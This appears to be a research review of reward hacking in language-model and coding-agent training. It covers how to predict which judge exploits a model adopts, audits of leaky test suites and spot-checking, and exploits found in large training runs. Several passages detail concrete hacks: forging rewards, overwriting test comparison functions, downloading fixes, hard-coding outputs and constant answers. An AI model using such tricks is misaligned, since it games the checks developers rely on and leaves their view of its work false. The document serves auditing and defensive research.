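Lyu and colleagues wanted to know which trick a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, would use first if its only reward came from a judge of maths answers. Their list of 14 tricks includes a lone "{" (which some judges accept), random characters, the word "True" and a fake system notice.

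The researchers measured two quantities before training. The *acceptance rate* is the share of 471 problems on which the judge accepts a trick as a correct answer. The *propensity* is how often the starting model produces the trick, which they estimated from 4,000 sampled answers. *Exposure* is the product of the two. Multiplying it by the 256 answers in each training step gives the number of times per step that the trick should be rewarded. The trick rewarded most often should be the first to dominate the model's answers.

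Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers matched any of the tricks, which would give an exposure below 0.03 rewards per step even with a judge that accepted them all. The researchers therefore raised the propensities by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of these with tricks. Each trick made up 6, 24 or 80 of the examples (0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%). The researchers rotated these doses across three starting models, so that every trick had every dose once while each judge's acceptance rates stayed the same.

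| Main runs | Judges | Problems | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 core runs | 4 | Hard in half the runs, easy in the other half | 7, all on hard problems |
| 9 runs to test whether the result transfers | 3 others | Hard | 5 |
| 3 control runs without planted tricks | 1 of the first 4 | Hard | 0 |

Each run lasted 300 steps. A trick counted as exploited if the rate of wrong answers that used it and satisfied the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive checks.

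The first trick to be exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs with an exploit. It had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of them and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 runs, it ranked first on neither factor.

Twelve out of twelve is weaker evidence than it looks, because the runs started from only three models, and runs from the same model shared propensities. Exposure also has a smaller advantage over acceptance rate in predicting whether a model will exploit a trick at all. In the core runs, an exploited trick had a higher exposure than an unexploited one in 97.4% of comparisons, and a higher acceptance rate in 93.7%. Acceptance rate alone therefore separates most of the dangerous tricks from the harmless ones, and propensity helps mainly in choosing between the dangerous ones.

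The judge's general accuracy did not help predict exploits. On hard problems, the model exploited one judge in all three runs, even though that judge was right on 97.9% of ordinary answers. It exploited another judge, which was right on 93.3%, in only one run.

### One exposure calculation

Ten more runs tested predictions the researchers had committed to before training. Six started from models with only two planted tricks, chosen so that exposure and one of its factors would give different predictions. In one run, the first trick was to claim that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer, and the second was to claim that unnamed theorems proved it.

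| | Appeal to algorithms | Appeal to theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 2.13% | 0.59% |
| Acceptance rate | 61% | 90% |
| Exposure (rewards per step) | 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.33 | 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.36 |

Acceptance rate alone would predict that the model exploits the appeal to theorems, but exposure predicts the appeal to algorithms. The timing of exploits in the main runs implied that the model would start exploiting the appeal to algorithms around step 82, with a 90% window from step 44 to step 153. It started at step 60 and never exploited the appeal to theorems.

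Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs, and each exploit began within its predicted window. However, the windows were wide, and every exploit began earlier than the central prediction. The researchers trained a starting model only if its highest exposure was at least 1.3 times the second highest, so these runs do not show how well exposure predicts the first exploit when the top two exposures are closer.

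The other four runs repeated earlier ones with one trick blocked by a fixed rule, as a designer might patch a known loophole. Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of these runs, while acceptance rate predicted it in none. In the two runs where the rule blocked the trick that had won the earlier run, another trick replaced it, and the first exploit came only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

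The one wrong prediction occurred because the product does not account for how often the judge accepts an average answer. Exposure was highest for the fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. But the judge accepted 26% of the starting model's answers overall, so the notice earned barely more than an average answer and training would reinforce it only weakly. The judge accepted the trick that won out in training 61% of the time. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of flawed rewards, describes a similar case in which a model did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time.

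### Why most of the tricks went unused

The 33 runs with planted tricks give 462 pairs of a run and a trick. Only 14 of these pairs (3%) ended in an exploit.

| Pairs of a run and a trick | Number | Exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems, any exposure | 168 | 0 |
| Hard problems, exposure below 1.92 | 270 | 0 |
| Hard problems, exposure of 1.92 or more | 24 | 14 |

The dividing line of 1.92 is the lowest exposure of any exploited trick in these runs. When a trick fell below that line, the judge rejected it, the model seldom produced it, or both.

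On easy problems, the model ignored tricks with exposures as high as 9.4, probably because each reward had less effect there. The training algorithm compares eight attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts a share q of them, an accepted attempt receives an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

The judges that the model could exploit accepted about 20% of attempts on hard problems, which gives an advantage of 1.9, and about 64% on easy problems, which gives 0.7. A successful trick on a hard problem therefore pushed the model more than twice as strongly as one on an easy problem. The two sets of problems came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

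The model did not exploit 10 of the 24 pairs in the last row. In nine of these, a trick with higher exposure came to fill most of the model's answers in the same run, which left the other tricks few chances to be rewarded. The tenth had the highest exposure in its run, 2.74, but the model exploited nothing within 300 steps.

Counting every unused trick as a false alarm would give the list of 14 a precision of 3%, even though the judges accepted many of those tricks. Tricks that the judges accept but that go unused need separate classification rules.

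An exposure below 1.92 does not guarantee safety either. In three of the six runs with two planted tricks, the second trick had an exposure between 0.89 and 1.46 but had replaced the first by step 300. The judge accepted the second trick more often, so it could still spread after the first had become common. Exposure predicts which exploit appears first, but a designer may care more about which one remains at the end.

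Rarer behaviours can also spread in other settings. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers at the AI company Prime Intellect asked a model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a chosen word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
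| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

With a batch size of 128, "Tuesday" had an exposure of about 0.2 rewards per step, roughly a tenth of 1.92, the lowest value that led to a first exploit in the maths runs. The learning rate was 100 times higher than in the maths runs, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that 1.92 is not a general threshold. The percentages look like counts out of 640 stories. If so, the figure for "Tuesday" is based on a single story.

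*SimHack* found that when hacking becomes dominant depends on the order of the problems, the number of attempts and the learning rate, as well as the starting rate of hacking. Its simulator learns from a few training runs and predicts when half of all attempts will be hacks under a different set-up. After learning from ten runs of a small model, it predicted the typical onset for eight unseen set-ups of a larger model with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each set-up. But the simulator needs earlier training runs on the same problems, and the experiments covered only two loopholes, both known in advance.

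### Using exposure to rank an analyst's findings

A designer could estimate exposure for each behaviour that a HAZOP team identifies, using scripts to measure how often the reward accepts it and samples from the starting model to measure how often it occurs. The second measurement requires access to the model, so an analyst who can only read the reward can say that a loophole exists but not how soon the model is likely to find it during training.

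The sampling takes fairly little compute, since the 4,000 answers that Lyu and colleagues used are about 5% of the number in one training run. If a trick appears in none of them, its propensity is below 0.075% with 95% confidence, and its exposure is at most 0.19 rewards per step.

Exposure is harder to use for a reward with degrees of success. The coding agent's penalty per call, for example, has no acceptance rate, but it can still reinforce stopping immediately, because an agent that does so earns 0 while an honest attempt that fails after 20 calls earns −0.20. For such a reward, a designer would have to multiply propensity by the behaviour's average advantage instead.

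The evidence also comes from one small model, one type of problem and runs of 300 steps. In the main runs, planted tricks replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. The share was only 3% to 3.8% in the six runs with two tricks, but planting still differs from how a model learns habits from ordinary data. A larger model might produce some tricks without planting, combine them or produce new ones.

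### Locating wrong rewards without predicting their cost

The tricks in those experiments make no attempt at the problem, but test suites also reward programs that look like honest attempts and contain mistakes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, a public collection with about three tests per task. A companion project supplies about 105 extra tests for each task. Zhang trained copies of one model with the original tests as the reward and other copies with only the extra tests, in five runs of 400 steps each, and preregistered the main analyses.

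Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the starting model. A task's *leakiness* is the share of programs that fail the extra tests among those that pass the original tests. If 10 of the 16 pass the original tests and 4 of those fail the extra tests, leakiness is 40%. Like exposure, leakiness depends on both what the model writes and what the reward accepts.

The audit predicted well which tasks would reward failing programs during training. Across 216 tasks, the Spearman correlation between a task's leakiness and the share of its training rewards that later went to failing programs was 0.80, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On the 77 tasks the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The correlations for two other models were 0.81 and 0.70.

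These errors did little measurable harm to the model's ability. On tasks outside the training set, the copies trained with the extra tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead on average. The upper 95% bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had registered as acceptable. The share of rewards that went to failing programs also barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Longer runs of 800 steps with the other two models showed no growth either, although the test on one of them could easily have missed a rise of a few points.

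The training score was much less reliable. It was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extra ones, and no comparable gap appeared on new tasks. A developer who watched only the reward would have overestimated what the model had learned.

The trend may be flat because correct and incorrect programs that pass the same task earn the same reward, so training does not favour the incorrect ones. All the reinforcement goes to incorrect code only when every passing attempt in a group is incorrect, which happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one pass. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, so the weak tests mainly rewarded existing mistakes.

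Zhang checked all 2,821 programs from the first model that were rewarded but failed the extra tests, and confirmed real bugs in 47.6%. The others included correct programs that failed because the extra tests were faulty, and programs that ran out of time. The figure had been 68.8% under an earlier version of the labelling rules, so registering a prediction does not remove the need to correct the labels. The correlation of 0.80 does not depend on these labels.

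The average could also hide losses on particular tasks. With the first model, training on the original tests lowered the score by 1.60 points on the 47 new tasks whose own tests were leaky. With the second model, it raised the score by 1.39 points. A designer can therefore use the audit to decide which tests to repair first, since 18 tasks accounted for about half of the rewarded failures, but not to predict which abilities will suffer if nobody repairs the tests.

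### Why the same error rate can do different damage

Zhang's result may not apply to loopholes that work on many tasks. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a reward that accepted one wrong answer to each. They kept this error rate fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of rewarded answers on average. After training, this share fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer was rewarded on only one problem, but ended at 16.0% when a single wrong answer was rewarded on all 64. A model uses the same parameters for every problem, so rewarding an answer on one problem makes it more likely on others. If the answer earns no reward on those other problems, training on them makes it less likely again.

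The ten runs averaged 16.0% but ended anywhere from 2% to 56%, and half of them finished below the starting level. A larger learning rate produced much stronger hacking. Widely accepted wrong answers did better than narrowly accepted ones at every learning rate for which training was stable, but whether hacking rose or fell overall depended on the training settings.

This could explain why the studies by Zhang and by Lyu and colleagues had such different results. A judge can wrongly accept a lone "{" on most problems, while a faulty Python program usually passes the tests of only one task. In the most persistent group of mistakes that Zhang examined, all 55 programs with real bugs were different. Li, Pandey and Chen offer the explanation only as a hypothesis, but analysts could usefully add to each finding an estimate of how many tasks would reward the same behaviour.

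Other audits have had similar trouble predicting the size of the damage. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain why an access-control rule had allowed or blocked a request. A program could calculate exactly which facts had mattered, so the researchers knew the true quality of every explanation. They then replaced the exact reward based on this calculation with flawed versions. Before training on each version, they measured how often it gave the worse of two explanations a higher score.

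| Reward | Prefers the worse explanation | True quality before training | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.731 | 0.871 |
| Checks whether the cited facts are enough to justify the decision | 20.8% | 0.731 | 0.667 |
| Checks only the decision | 50.4% | 0.731 | 0.714 |

The second reward cannot detect irrelevant facts, and the model learned to pad its explanations with them. The third reward was no better than chance at choosing between explanations, but it did less harm because nearly every answer received full marks, which left the model with nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps.

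To predict the type of failure, the researchers combined this measure with whether the reward was too generous or too strict on average and how often it reached its maximum in a short pilot. The same type of failure occurred when they changed the model and training settings. Padding did some harm in all ten repeat runs, but the amount did not replicate.

### Predicting whether spot checks will stop an exploit

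In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted whether different plans for spot-checking answers would stop a model from using a known hack, not which loophole it would find. They recorded predictions for 16 training runs, and 13 held. The runs began when about a quarter of the model's attempts already used the hack. A stronger but more resource-intensive check then examined some of the passing answers and penalised any hacks it caught.

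They took a sample of about 1,000 problems at the start of each run and calculated the total push that training would give to hacks under the plan. They predicted that hacks would fall below 2% of attempts by the last ten steps if the total was negative, and would make up 10% or more if it was positive. On one set of programming problems, for example, they correctly predicted that checking a tenth of the passing answers would fail to stop hacking and that checking a fifth would work. Hacking ended above 40% in both runs that checked a tenth and below 0.3% in both runs that checked a fifth.

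The three misses were narrow. The rule predicted that hacking would stop in two runs, which ended at 2.19% and 3.44%, and persist in a third, which ended at 7.9%. A separate prediction, that hacking would stay below 10% in a continuation of the third run, failed badly when hacking rose to 40.5%. The researchers did not compare their rule with a simpler one, so it is hard to know how difficult the 13 correct predictions were to make.

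The predicted size of a plan's effect on hacking was less informative than the predicted direction. In one test, a plan predicted to discourage hacks more strongly had a hacking rate of 47.8%, compared with 31.3% for the plan it was meant to improve on.

### Loopholes outside the list

In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, an exploit counted only if it matched one of the 14 tricks, so the list was certain to have 100% recall against recorded exploits. If the model had discovered a fifteenth trick, exposure could not have ranked it, because nobody would have measured its propensity or acceptance rate.

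Zhang's audit doesn't need a list of behaviours because it compares the results of two test suites on whatever the model writes. But it cannot detect a wrong program that passes both suites, and it can miss one that did not appear among the 16 samples. Across the three models, three tasks had a leakiness of zero, but more than half of the programs that training later rewarded on them failed the extra tests. The audit had found only one to four passing programs for each of those tasks.

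EleutherAI, a research group, used early versions of a model to forecast which known coding exploits it would later learn. The forecasts distinguished between the 6 exploits that emerged and 10 cases in which none did. The group considers this test too easy because it mostly compared models trained on exploits with models trained on ordinary data. It also notes that a model can find exploits that nobody is monitoring.

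All these methods rank or locate failures that somebody can already recognise, so they cannot measure what share of the real loopholes an analyst's list contains. Testing for omissions requires a system that is free to find loopholes nobody listed, as some systems have done in large training runs.

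## Exploits found only during large training runs

In a large training run, a model makes thousands of attempts at each step, so it has many chances to find loopholes that no analyst listed. A few developers now publish the exploits they found when they searched such runs. Their reports show which kinds of loopholes tend to be missed by audits done before training, though none of the developers set out to measure recall.

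### 305 fixes during one run

The company General Reasoning trained the model in *Avalon-M1* to work in teams of up to nine agents. The teams practised in 147 environments, with tasks that included fixing bugs, writing a compiler and betting on cricket. The developers had audited the environments before launch, but write that "the real test came during training". They therefore audited 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days and merged 305 fixes during the run.

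Each audit collected every tool result, reward and error message. The developers looked for impossible events, such as a session with two final results, and for environments where many sessions crashed. They also searched for suspicious commands, such as those that read the grader's files or downloaded code from the internet.

A fourth check used only the scores. When many sessions end on exactly the same score, the agents have usually given one constant answer. In one environment, agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in web browsers. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended on exactly 28.74, which an agent could get by printing "error" for every program. The best honest result was only a third higher. The developers also rebuilt the work from the three best sessions in each environment to see what it did. These checks can reveal an exploit that nobody has thought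 of, whereas a search for suspicious commands mostly finds known ones.

| Flaw | Example | Environments with a fix |
|---|---|---|
| The environment reveals the answer | An error message meant to help the agent retry contains it | 60 |
| A constant answer earns a high score | A graphics driver rejects every program, which is the right result in 93% of the visible compile tests | 16 |
| Existing software does the work | A text parser "written from scratch" is a renamed copy of a library | 15 |
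| The agent can recover the solution or forge the result | The test runner reads the reward from a file that the agent can create | 14 |
| The reward favours the wrong behaviour | The reward grows with the number of tool calls | 11 |
| The agent stores the expected outputs | A compiler looks up the results of the visible test programs | 2 |

Some environments appear in several rows. Seven other categories cover problems such as crashes, broken tasks and grading errors, so many of the 305 fixes probably did not close a loophole.

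The developers found many of these kinds of flaws in training runs before they found them in code review. A HAZOP would catch the most common kind only if its node for the environment covered all the text the agent sees, including error messages.

### Screening until an attacker finds nothing

Xiaomi relied more on attacking its tasks before training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two large models, describes how the developers removed build logs, cached files and later versions of the code from their coding tasks, and cut off network access. They then told a "hack agent" to look for remaining loopholes, using exploits from earlier experiments as examples. It found many loopholes that the developers had never seen in training and that their clean-up had not covered.

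The developers fixed these weaknesses and ran the agent again, and the new rounds repeatedly exposed more. They tracked the share of environments found hackable in each round and stopped when the agent could not exploit any of them.

That result depends on how well the agent searches. General Reasoning's developers checked a public collection of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks and found that 519 still had the solution on the project's main branch. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) report that two thirds of Xiaomi's released environments have leaks in their stored history. They do not explain how they counted, and they are seeking support for a team that would audit such environments. The released tasks may also differ from the ones Xiaomi screened, but if they are the same, the hack agent missed a well-known loophole in hundreds of them.

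Xiaomi continued to audit attempts during training. On most coding tasks, a separate model compared attempts at the same problem and gave zero reward to any it confirmed had relied on a leaked or outside answer. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the run for both models.

With about 25,000 attempts per step, 2% would still be 500 attempts, which could all use one loophole or many different ones. The low rate is also only weak evidence that the environments were sound, because the model earned nothing from the hacks that the grader caught, and the figure leaves out any that it missed. Some unwanted behaviour also did not fit the definition. To pass more tests, models trained without this grader increasingly suppressed errors, relaxed validation checks and changed settings just for the evaluation.

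### When a repair moves the exploit

A model that loses one way to earn reward may switch to another. This is called *displacement*, and it occurred on a small scale when Lyu and colleagues blocked a winning trick. General Reasoning's developers saw it in OpenSWE, a set of bug-fixing tasks whose stored project history included the real fix. They removed the later history, but an audit afterwards found that the model had downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest, and accounted for about 87% of the total reward.

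Blocking the whole network would have broken tasks that need to install software, so the developers allowed only certain addresses. A public package registry could still supply later versions of the code under repair, so the developers had to block each task's own project, and copies of it under other names, before they could allow the registry.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* tests displacement experimentally. A model attacks the grading of a task, and another copy of the model repairs the flaws the attack exposed. The repaired grading must still accept known honest solutions and a new attempt to solve the task. The next attack targets the repaired version. The table shows this process for one task, a bug fix in the astronomy library Astropy.

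| Repair | Next successful attack |
|---|---|
| Grade the work in a separate sandbox | Submit altered tests along with the code |
| Accept only the repaired code file, and supply the tests separately | Replace the library function that compares results with one that does nothing |
| Use an independent comparison function | Overwrite that function while the tests run |
| Write the comparisons directly into the tests | Fabricate answers, skip tests or exit early |
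| Check correctness independently and require every test to run | None in three attempts by a stronger model |

The researchers also tested how often a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, could cheat on 102 tasks after different numbers of repair rounds. The model had no help, a list of publicly known exploits, or access to the grading code.

| Version of the tasks | No help | Known exploits | Grading code |
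|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Grading in a separate sandbox | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds of repair | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| After 15 rounds of repair | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

The list of known exploits made attacks on the original tasks much more successful. After grading was moved to a separate sandbox, attackers with the list did worse than attackers with no help, perhaps because it led them to try routes that no longer worked. An analyst who prepares by reading about famous hacks could have the same problem, with high recall on an unprotected reward and low recall on one that a developer has already repaired.

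Attackers who could read the grading code still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts after 15 rounds. When the researchers instead collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task and then made a single repair, the rate was 72.5%, and fewer honest attempts passed.

Displacement complicates the reference set because a repair can expose an old loophole or create a new one. In the Astropy task, the replaceable library function was there from the start, so an analyst who examined the original grading and didn't list it would have missed a loophole. The third repair introduced the independent comparison function, so nobody could have listed the attack on it beforehand. An evaluator therefore needs to keep every version of the reward and score each list against the version its analyst saw. Running an exploit on earlier versions shows whether the loophole was already there.

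### Why these reports give no recall figure

*Avalon-M1*, *MiMo-V2.6* and *IQuest-Q1* (2026) do not report how many of the exploits found during training had been predicted. *IQuest-Q1*'s developers base their blocking rules on hacking they have observed and refine them as audits detect more.

*Avalon-M1* provides some evidence from its compiler environment. The developers had foreseen that an agent might store the expected outputs of the visible test programs, so they also graded each compiler on copies of those programs with different variable names and spacing. One agent got round this by generating the outputs with an existing compiler and looking them up with a key that ignored names and spacing. It recognised all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. The developers had predicted the mechanism but not the version that defeated their fix, so whether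 this counts as a miss depends on whether one counts mechanisms or versions.

In another environment, agents had to write a database server in the Rust programming language, and one submitted a Rust program that only started a Python server. The developers had identified this risk in their analysis and set up a jail to prevent it, but the jail had never worked.

The developers also describe an attack they have not seen. An agent could simultaneously replace several of the tools that check its environment, so that together they hide the changes. The developers made this prediction after the run, so it can only count towards recall in a later one.

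Three cases are far too few to estimate recall, which requires a count of distinct loopholes and a record of which ones were listed before training. The published totals don't provide that count. The 305 fixes include crashes and broken tasks, the 60 is a number of environments, and Xiaomi's 2% is a share of attempts.

Repairs made before launch also distort the record, as they do in accident records. An audit may therefore have been either good or poor even if training was the first to reveal many kinds of flaw.

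### A log that would make misses countable

A developer could solve most of these problems by keeping four records. The examples below use the coding agent.

| Record | Example entry | What it allows an evaluator to do |
|---|---|---|
| Dated predictions | 1 March, reward version 4: the agent copies the fix from the project's history | Separate foresight from hindsight |
| Matching rule | Two findings match if the same repair stops both | Stop a vague prediction from matching every later exploit |
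| Fixes made | 3 March, version 5: later history removed, old version saved | Identify loopholes that training could no longer reveal, and loopholes that a repair created |
| Exploits seen | 20 March, version 5: the agent downloads the fix, first noticed through unusually high scores | Count distinct exploits and check whether each was on the list |

Suppose the analysts list 30 real loopholes and the developer repairs 20 of them before launch. The model then exploits 12 loopholes in training. Four were on the list but had not been repaired, five were in the original reward but not on the list, and later repairs created the other three.

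| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Predicted exploits as a share of all exploits seen | 4/12 = 33% |
| The same, without the three loopholes that repairs created | 4/9 = 44% |
| The same, plus 8 repaired loopholes that the model would have exploited | 12/17 = 71% |
| Listed loopholes as a share of all known loopholes in the original reward | 30/35 = 86% |

A developer who logs predictions and exploits but not fixes can calculate only the first figure, which seriously understates the analysts' performance. To obtain the third, the developer could restore each repaired loophole in a copy of the reward and run a short training trial, or estimate the loophole's exposure if the trials would take too much computing power. The loopholes need to be restored one at a time because a dominant exploit can prevent others from appearing. The last figure is only an upper limit on recall.

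The log also needs to record how the developer searched for exploits, because only checks that do not rely on the analysts' list, such as General Reasoning's search for repeated scores, can reveal exploits the list missed.

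## Reported loopholes that are wrong or never exploited

When an evaluator compares a list of predictions with a training log, some predictions will have no matching exploit. An exploit might be missing for several reasons, most of which do not mean that the analyst was wrong.

| Why no exploit matches the finding | Example for the coding agent | How to check | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer accepts the behaviour | The agent fixes the bug in a different way from the reference solution | Compare the behaviour with the written design intent | False alarm |
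| The behaviour earns no extra reward | The agent makes its commands end in an error, but the counter registers them anyway | Script the behaviour and score it | False alarm |
| The model never tries it | No attempt starts a second agent from the command line | Sample the model's attempts | Real but unexploited |
| A rival exploit takes over | Nearly every attempt rewrites the tests, so hardly any hard-code the outputs | Block the rival and train again | Real but unexploited |
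| Training ends or a repair comes first | The designer restores the original tests after 100 steps | Restore the loophole in a copy of the reward and train for longer | Real, outcome unknown |

Suppose an analyst lists 20 findings and the model exploits four. Of the other 16, three describe acceptable behaviour, two earn no extra reward, five never occur in any attempt, two lose out to a competing strategy, and four have an unknown outcome because training ended or the loophole was fixed first. Only the five that describe acceptable behaviour or earn no extra reward are false alarms, so the analyst's precision is 15/20, or 75%. Counting all 16 as false alarms would wrongly give 4/20, or 20%.

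Ten high-exposure tricks went unexploited on hard problems in the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, nine of them because they lost to a rival.

A script can show whether a behaviour earns reward, but not whether the designer would object to it. If the design intent does not cover a case, such as whether the agent may delete an obsolete test, the designer has to decide before the evaluator can score the finding.

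### When a repair or the end of training comes first

In an invented example, an analyst has listed ten real loopholes and training lasts 300 steps. The designer closes one loophole at step 100 that might have been exploited at step 200. Statisticians call such an outcome *censored*, because observation stopped before it could occur.

| Step | Loopholes open and unexploited | What happens next | Estimated share still unexploited |
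|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | The designer repairs 2 | 100% |
| 50 | 8 | The model exploits 1 | 7/8 = 88% |
| 100 | 7 | The designer repairs 3 | 88% |
| 150 | 4 | The model exploits 1 | 7/8 × 3/4 = 66% |
| 300 | 3 | Training ends | 66% |

The model exploited two of the ten loopholes, or 20%, but using that figure means assuming it would never have exploited the five that the designer repaired. Leaving those five out gives 2/5, or 40%, but discards the evidence that three of them went unexploited for 100 steps. The last column uses the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers apply to patients who leave a trial early. It counts each loophole only while the model could still exploit it. By this estimate, the model would have exploited 34% of the loopholes within 300 steps if nobody had repaired any.

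This estimate assumes that the repaired loopholes were no more dangerous than the others. Designers probably repair the most worrying ones first, so 34% is probably too low. Without the assumption, the share could be from 20% to 70%, depending on how many of the five repaired loopholes the model would have exploited.

A run can also be too short to show whether the model would exploit a loophole. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, every exploited trick had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before it counted as an exploit. A trick with an exposure of 0.25 would earn only 75 rewards in 300 steps at its starting rate, or 195 if it sped up as much as the fastest exploited trick did. The run would probably end before anyone could tell whether the model was going to exploit it. In three of the runs with two planted tricks, the second trick became an exploit 10, 20 and 130 steps after the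 first. An evaluator who had stopped each run at its first exploit would have recorded all three of these second tricks as unexploited.

### Exploits that were correct fixes

An attacker who passes the tests may have found a loophole or may have solved the task. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan measured how often an AI attacker's "exploits" were correct answers. Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, the tests that a fix must pass, and the first 30 lines of each reference solution, and told it to pass the tests without solving the problem.

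Rajan ran 127 of the proposed patches, and 25 passed, on 14 of the 49 tasks. Five of the 25 made the same changes as the reference solution. For the other 20, a second AI model wrote short programs that called the changed code with 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan compared the results with those of the reference solution. Two patches gave the same result on every input, and the other 18, on 11 tasks, gave a different result on at least one.

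One Django task requires web responses to handle a data type called memoryview. The attacker submitted a patch that returned the literal word "memoryview" whatever the data contained, which is plainly a hack. It also submitted a correct fix that converted the data with a different function from the reference solution and got the same result.

The share of hackable tasks depends on how strict the check is.

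| What makes a task hackable | Tasks | Share of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| A patch passes the tests | 14 | 28.6% |
| A passing patch behaves differently from the reference solution | 11 | 22.4% |
| A person who reads the patch also considers it a hack | 8 | 16.3% |
| The patch behaves differently on an input that the bug report describes | 4 | 8.2% |

The 22.4% figure excludes three tasks on which the attacker found only the correct fix, but it may still include some false alarms, because a patch can differ from the reference solution and still be correct. For example, one Django patch, which Rajan marked as borderline, made the main change in the reference solution but left a related function unchanged. The 8.2% figure is more conservative, but it leaves out hacks that break something the bug report does not mention.

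Correct fixes were much more common when the attacker was not shown an excerpt from the reference solution. Rajan gave a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the same task three times without the excerpt. Of its 91 passing patches, 28 were the reference solution, and the model had labelled one of them a "minimal true fix". With the excerpt, 6 of 141 were. When a bug needs only a small change, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the right one. The model may also have memorised some of these public solutions. Either way, an evaluator who uses an AI attacker needs a reference solution to check its reports against.

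### The rate belongs to the attacker as well as the tests

The stronger model also found far more real hacks in the same tests.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks of 49 | Tasks with a difference on an input in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 (22.4%) | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, three runs | 28, 29 and 28 (57.8% on average) | 12, 11 and 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the excerpt, three runs | 14, 18 and 15 (32.0% on average) | 5, 7 and 3 |

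Sonnet 5.5's three runs with the excerpt had almost the same totals but did not flag all the same tasks. Together they found 35 of the 49 hackable tasks (71%). The published counts imply that all three runs found 21 of these tasks, two runs found 8, and a single run found 6. Chao's formula then estimates a total of 36.5, so more runs of this model would probably add little. A different attacker could still find others, since all three runs miss the same kinds of loopholes.

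Some of the increase from 22.4% to 57.8% could be false alarms. A person read the passing patches from Sonnet 4, but nobody read the 179 differing patches from Sonnet 5.5, which may include valid alternative fixes. The count based on inputs in the bug report is less likely to include false alarms, and it also rose, from 4 tasks to between 9 and 12.

### Why leaderboard scores could not validate the audit

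Comparing pass rates might let a developer check an audit without testing every exploit. If weak tests make a task easier to pass, AI models should pass hackable tasks more often than others. Rajan looked for this pattern in 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, comparing tasks that people had rated as equally difficult.

The comparison of pass rates favoured the unchecked list of 14 tasks over the more accurate list, which leaves out three tasks with only correct fixes. Submissions passed the 14 tasks 14.1 percentage points more often than the others, and 123 of the 134 submissions showed a gap in that direction. But every submission attempted the same 49 tasks, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than 123 independent results would be. When Rajan drew random sets of tasks with the same mix of difficulty, 8% had a gap at least as large. Removing the three tasks reduced the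 gap to 7.6 points, which about a quarter of the random sets matched.

Sonnet 5.5's first run gave a gap of 28.6 points, and at most one in 2,000 random sets had a gap that large. However, an attacker can hack a task only if it can produce a passing patch, and such tasks are probably easier for other models to pass honestly too. The attacker passed 32 tasks in that run, 28 of them hackable, and all 32 together had nearly the same gap (27.1 points). When compared with random sets of tasks that the attacker could pass, the hackable tasks no longer had a statistically significant gap (p = 0.09).

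Pooling the three runs produced a significant difference (p = 0.014), so weak tests probably raise scores a little. But most of the correlation reflects how easy a task is to pass, and an audit full of correct fixes would show the same correlation.

### Wrong answers among rewarded training data

Developers trained the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B on 5,016 attempts from the SWE-smith collection, all of which had passed their tests. Rajan examined 873 of these attempts, each on a different task and with code that differed from the reference solution.

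| Result | Attempts | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Different behaviour on at least one input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Different behaviour on an input that the bug report describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Wrong, according to an AI reviewer who examined those 169 | 60 | 6.9% |

The reviewer considered 91 of the 169 cases harmless because they differed only in details such as ordering or formatting. The reviewer could not decide on another 18. In 15 of the harmless cases, the attempt followed the bug report more closely than the reference solution did. An evaluator who treated the reference as the only right answer would have counted some better answers as hacks.

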